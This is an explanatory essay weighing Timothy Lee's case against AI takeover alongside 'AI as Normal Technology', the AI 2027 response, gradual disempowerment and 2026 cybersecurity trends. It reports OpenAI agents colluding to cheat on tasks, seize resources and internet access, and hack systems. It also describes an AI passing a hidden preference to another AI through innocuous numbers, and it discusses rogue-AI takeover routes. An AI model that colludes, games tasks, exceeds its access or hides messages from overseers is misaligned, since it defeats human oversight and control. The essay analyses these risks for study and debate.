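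A reader of the review wrote in Understanding AI that an AI strong enough to compete with the best would be just as capable of destroying everyone, and would not love people more because they had asked for its help. Another warned that a hostile AI might pose as the ideal defence against a more obvious threat. Whether Lee's answer works depends largely on why the first AI went wrong:

| Cause of the trouble | Another copy of the same model | A rival company's model |
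|---|---|---|
| Bad instructions given to one copy | Probably able to help | Probably able to help |
| A fault from that model's training | Likely to share the fault | May be able to help |
| A fault in training methods that all companies use | Likely to share the fault | Likely to share the fault |

Prompting deals well with the first cause. With the second, new instructions leave the fault in the model's weights, and fine-tuning might only teach the model to hide it. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about the third, because they think current training methods cannot reliably produce the intended goals. Lee agrees with them about the methods, so his defence works only if the faults differ between models or are mild enough that a flawed AI still does useful work. That is plausible, since people already get useful work from imperfect models, but it is less certain for models that can tell when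 helping people would mean giving up an opportunity.

The defending AIs might also cooperate with the rogue one. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that a balance of power between companies or countries is little help if their AIs have more in common with one another than with people. Lee's readers gave reasons to doubt that the AIs would cooperate. Hundreds of thousands of copies would be working for different people on different tasks. An AI that betrayed its users would risk being replaced by a competitor, and other models could help to catch it. The second-best AI would also have a reason not to cooperate, since the best one might be a threat to it once humanity was gone.

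Events in 2026 make cooperation among AIs harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that groups of OpenAI agents worked together that summer to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. The agents debated, pressured one another, chose leaders and made sacrifices for the group. This weakens Lee's hope that a company could rely on other copies of its own model, but because the agents all came from one company, it does not show that Anthropic's or Google's models would have joined them. People may also be unable to follow what AIs tell one another. The Argument describes an experiment in which one AI passed its choice of favourite animal to another through what looked like an ordinary list of numbers.

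### How quickly would institutions notice?

Lee expects institutions to spot a rogue AI early. He was thinking of weapons factories, which neighbours and satellites can see, but an intruder in a computer system may leave nothing visible to outsiders.

The hacking by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 counts against Lee's confidence, at least about computers. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, the agents had been breaking loose since May, but OpenAI disclosed the hacking only at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that things were much worse than the company had first implied.

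However, hacking a company does not give an AI control of a police force or an army. Lee said institutions would stop a rogue AI before it became a global threat, and late disclosure alone does not refute that. Franzen reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, late disclosure would matter far more.

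Institutions may also fail to act on a danger they have noticed. The reviewer in The Argument doubts that they would follow even a perfect plan for containing a superintelligence. The United States had failed to stop sales of its own valuable chips to China, its main rival, and people everywhere were running code written by AI without checking it.

### Giving power away

Lee's argument about resources assumes that institutions will keep their power. They might instead give it to AI a little at a time, which is called gradual disempowerment after a 2025 paper of that name. A company that lets AI make its decisions may beat one that waits for human managers, and an army may fear that its enemy will automate first. Each company or army can have good reasons to hand over more control, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

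Governments and companies now have to take some account of people because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of that work, governments and companies can ignore people. Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but very bad outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy, breaks democratic institutions and causes human productivity to collapse. This outcome involves no malicious superintelligence, and Carvalho sees its closest precedent in what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

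A reader of Lee's first essay asked in Understanding AI why a takeover had to be fast, and was told that the essay dealt only with fast ones. To prevent slower takeovers, Lee proposes keeping AI out of key positions. Another reader replied that this would mean giving up much of what AI and robots could do in the physical world, a loss that would grow as people came to depend on them. A reader of the 2025 review compared society to an addict who could always, in theory, stop buying from the dealer.

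Leaving decisions to AI would become a takeover if voters and governments tried to take control back and the AI systems stopped them. By then the systems might be running the factories, power stations and weapons that Lee counts among humanity's advantages. It would not be a takeover if voters and governments left decisions to AI willingly and could take them back. Nor would it be an AI takeover if a few people used AI they owned to dominate everyone else, because people would still be in control.

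## How Lee's view compares with "AI as normal technology"

Lee's position is close to the better-known view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote it and whom Lee had praised in 2024, compare AI to electricity and the internet, general-purpose technologies that changed a great deal over decades. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, not that its effects will be minor. They think keeping it under control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. This is their median expectation, and they attach no probabilities to it.

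They expect slow effects because a new ability matters little until people put it to use. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, gives examples of the stages and of what slows each one down:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Capable models are often unreliable |
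| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

### Capability and power

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the thing to measure is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Like Lee, they attribute humanity's power to its technology rather than its brains. On this view, an AI could pass every test its makers set and still control nothing. But this does not rule out a takeover, because an AI that gained control of factories and power stations would also gain the power they provide.

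Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both abilities matter to Lee's case because an AI that could forecast how societies behave would need fewer experiments, and one that could persuade anyone to do anything would soon have allies.

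They think trained people are already close to the limit in these areas, because chance decides part of the outcome. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², and skill cannot reduce the first part. Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning and a team of experts says 60 per cent. The team's expected score is 0.22, and a perfect forecaster's would be 0.21.

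However, the "true" probability depends on what the forecaster knows. If secret polls justified a forecast of 95 per cent, an AI that had read them would have an expected score of about 0.05. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in their newsletter that better data improves forecasts. They expect trained people with the same data to do about as well as the AI, but a rogue AI with stolen data would have no reason to share it. The prediction about persuasion is also narrow, because it does not cover an AI that pays people for work that seems to be in their interest.

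### The "Princeton School"

Lee was already an ally when the essay appeared. In October 2024 he wrote in Understanding AI that Narayanan and Kapoor's new book, *AI Snake Oil*, included his favourite case for scepticism about existential risk. As a Princeton graduate himself, he named their outlook the "Princeton School of AI Safety". He drew six principles from the book:

1. AI becomes more general step by step, and no single step separates "general" AI from the rest.
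2. Recursive self-improvement is not new, because programmers have used software to build better software for decades.
3. New abilities often require experience of the real world.
4. People owe their power to technology, and AI adds to it, so people using AI are the real superintelligence.
5. Defenders can use powerful AI as well as attackers.
6. Safety rules should deal with specific threats instead of trying to make AI models safe in general.

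Lee added that by the time AI can do everything a human researcher does, research may already be so automated that there is little left to speed up. That depends on how much of the total time the remaining human work takes. If machines did 90% of the tasks but the 10% left to people took most of the time, automating those last tasks could still speed up research a lot.

### Where they disagree

Lee expects superhuman AI sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor do, since he thinks a decade of progress will be enough to make it a serious question. In their book, Narayanan and Kapoor called human-level general AI a "serious long-term possibility", but wrote that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet". In late 2025 they still expected humans to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

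They also disagree about whether superintelligence is a useful idea. Lee treats it as a real possibility and asks what such a system could do. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "incoherent as usually conceptualized", partly because intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. Lee's approach works better in a debate about takeover, because an AI doesn't have to lead on every measure to be dangerous.

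"AI as Normal Technology" depends much more on slow adoption than Lee's argument does. The paper argues that better models will not remove the obstacles to adoption, but it keeps this economic case separate from its case about safety. On safety, it argues that people can control AI without aligning it and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Lee relies on the need for experiments and on the resources that institutions already hold. If companies adopted AI very quickly, the paper's economic case would fail, but Lee's argument that an AI could not seize power by cleverness would still hold. However, the danger he does accept, that people would hand power over to AI, would come sooner.

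### Securing laboratories and power plants

Despite these differences, they recommend similar policies. Narayanan and Kapoor want better protection against laboratory leaks and continued regulation of the components needed to engineer viruses. Lee similarly advises keeping power plants off the internet and drones under human control. These measures also protect against terrorists and hostile governments, so they are worth having whatever the odds of an AI takeover.

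Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restricting the models themselves would work. They argue that until a superintelligent AI exists, researchers can only speculate about how to align it. In the World Bank slides, Narayanan adds that limiting powerful AI to a few actors ("nonproliferation") would make any shock more sudden. Lee gives California's failed bill SB 1047 as an example of the approach they question. It would have required developers to vouch for a model's safety before the public could use it.

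Disconnecting a power plant from the internet can keep out an AI that attacks from outside, but not one that the operators have installed themselves. The policy therefore works only as long as operators are willing to give up the benefits of using AI in such places.

### Have defenders kept the advantage?

Software is the most direct test of this optimism. Lee repeated with approval the 2024 argument that "defenders will continue to have the advantage over attackers" because they have the same bug-finding tools as attackers and can check software before releasing it.

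AI has since multiplied the number of known flaws. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Across the industry, people had publicly disclosed 100,000 flaws that year, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 per cent. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar share for flaws that AI discovered. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck said that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

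These figures favour the defenders, but less than they seem to. The share can fall while attacks increase, because the total is growing faster, and the count leaves out attacks nobody has noticed. AI also tends to find serious flaws. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, the flaws AI finds are more likely than others to allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine from a distance.

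Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, which has become harder than finding them. Engineers now put emergency patches into core systems within hours, often without full testing. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 internal staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to outages at several banks and the National Security Agency that November. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* concludes that the limits of patching give attackers "asymmetric benefits", even though AI also helps defenders write patches faster and reduces defects in new software.

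Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, still thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he hopes the number of new flaws will peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying problems. That is plausible, since a program that changes slowly contains a limited number of flaws. The 2024 claim could therefore be wrong for some years but right in the long run.

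A rogue AI might act before those years have passed. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. Defenders with early access to the best American models therefore have some time to patch their systems before rivals catch up. They would not have that head start if a leading company's own model went rogue.

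### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. The group responded to the essay later in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The response is addressed to Narayanan and Kapoor, but parts of it also apply to Lee.

Critics of the essay "AI as Normal Technology" argue that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption, whereas the essay looks at the most cautious. Hospitals have been slow to buy AI tools that predict sepsis, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the essay, reply in their newsletter of the same name that such surveys often mix trivial uses with serious ones. In an American Medical Association survey, only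 about 12 per cent of doctors said in 2024 that they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. But the *AI 2027* scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armies, so figures about doctors are of little help in judging it.

Their argument about learning from experience is a more serious problem for Lee. Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor took Waymo's slow progress as a sign that the need for real-world data limits AI. The *AI 2027* team points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the limit may be how inefficiently current AI learns. Teenagers already have years of experience with moving objects and other people, but a general AI model might also bring a lot of knowledge to a new task. Lee gives no reason why AI should always need more practice than a human.

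They also see no reason why the best human performance should be the best possible. In 1980, an observer might have thought that no one could forecast better than professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who could, and new methods of combining forecasts did better still. These writers admit, however, that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most fields.

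They accept that control without alignment is useful while AI is near human level, but they expect it to fail against something much more capable, which they compare to the Israeli intelligence service Mossad. A good password stops an ordinary criminal but not a determined spy agency, so spy agencies also check the loyalty of their own staff. Lee has conceded that nobody can reliably build loyalty into an AI, so he depends on external controls even more than most of his opponents.

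### A joint statement

Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the reply mostly failed to address their argument, because it treated recursive self-improvement as the main question and they did not. The two sides still wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres, and that secret, rapid progress in AI would be dangerous. Lee's advice about power plants and drones is consistent with these points.

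They also agreed that the normal-technology view applies only until "strong AGI" arrives, which they define as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. If companies developed and deployed such AI within a decade, even Narayanan and Kapoor would say that their view had failed or was no longer useful. If strong AGI came more gradually, the view might remain helpful. Lee's claim is bolder in this respect, because he argues that a takeover would remain unlikely even after AI surpassed people.

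Such forecasts can become outdated quickly. In the statement, both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 are already evidence against this, at least in a field that doesn't need laboratory experiments.

### If AI begins to improve itself

In July 2026 Narayanan gave a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends the "AI as normal technology" framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but denies that superintelligence would automatically follow. An AI might build its own successor and still not think like a human, transform the economy or become superintelligent.

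Lee expects self-improvement to work best where a computer can check the result. It might make models much faster and more efficient without making them more creative. Progress elsewhere would still be limited by the outside world. New medical treatments often need trials that involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years, and chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead. He thinks a surprising number of tasks have similar limits and that people are already close to them.

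The weather is a good example of a limit that no intelligence can remove. Clinical trials are a weaker example, because they are slow partly to protect patients, a concern a rogue AI would not share. Narayanan also concedes that people will keep control only if they fight for it politically. He argues that a world in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would already be a catastrophe for democracy, even if the AI were aligned. Lee also worries about people handing over power, but he is more confident that institutions will refuse to do so.

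Narayanan's condition lets him say that a sudden break would fall outside what he set out to describe. Lee's argument has to hold even after such a break, because he set out to explain why a superhuman AI could not take over. If self-improvement left the leading models a few months apart and similar in ability, people could still turn to the second-best AI for help. If it put one model far ahead, that defence would probably fail, and Lee would have to rely on the AI's need for experiments, factories and human help.
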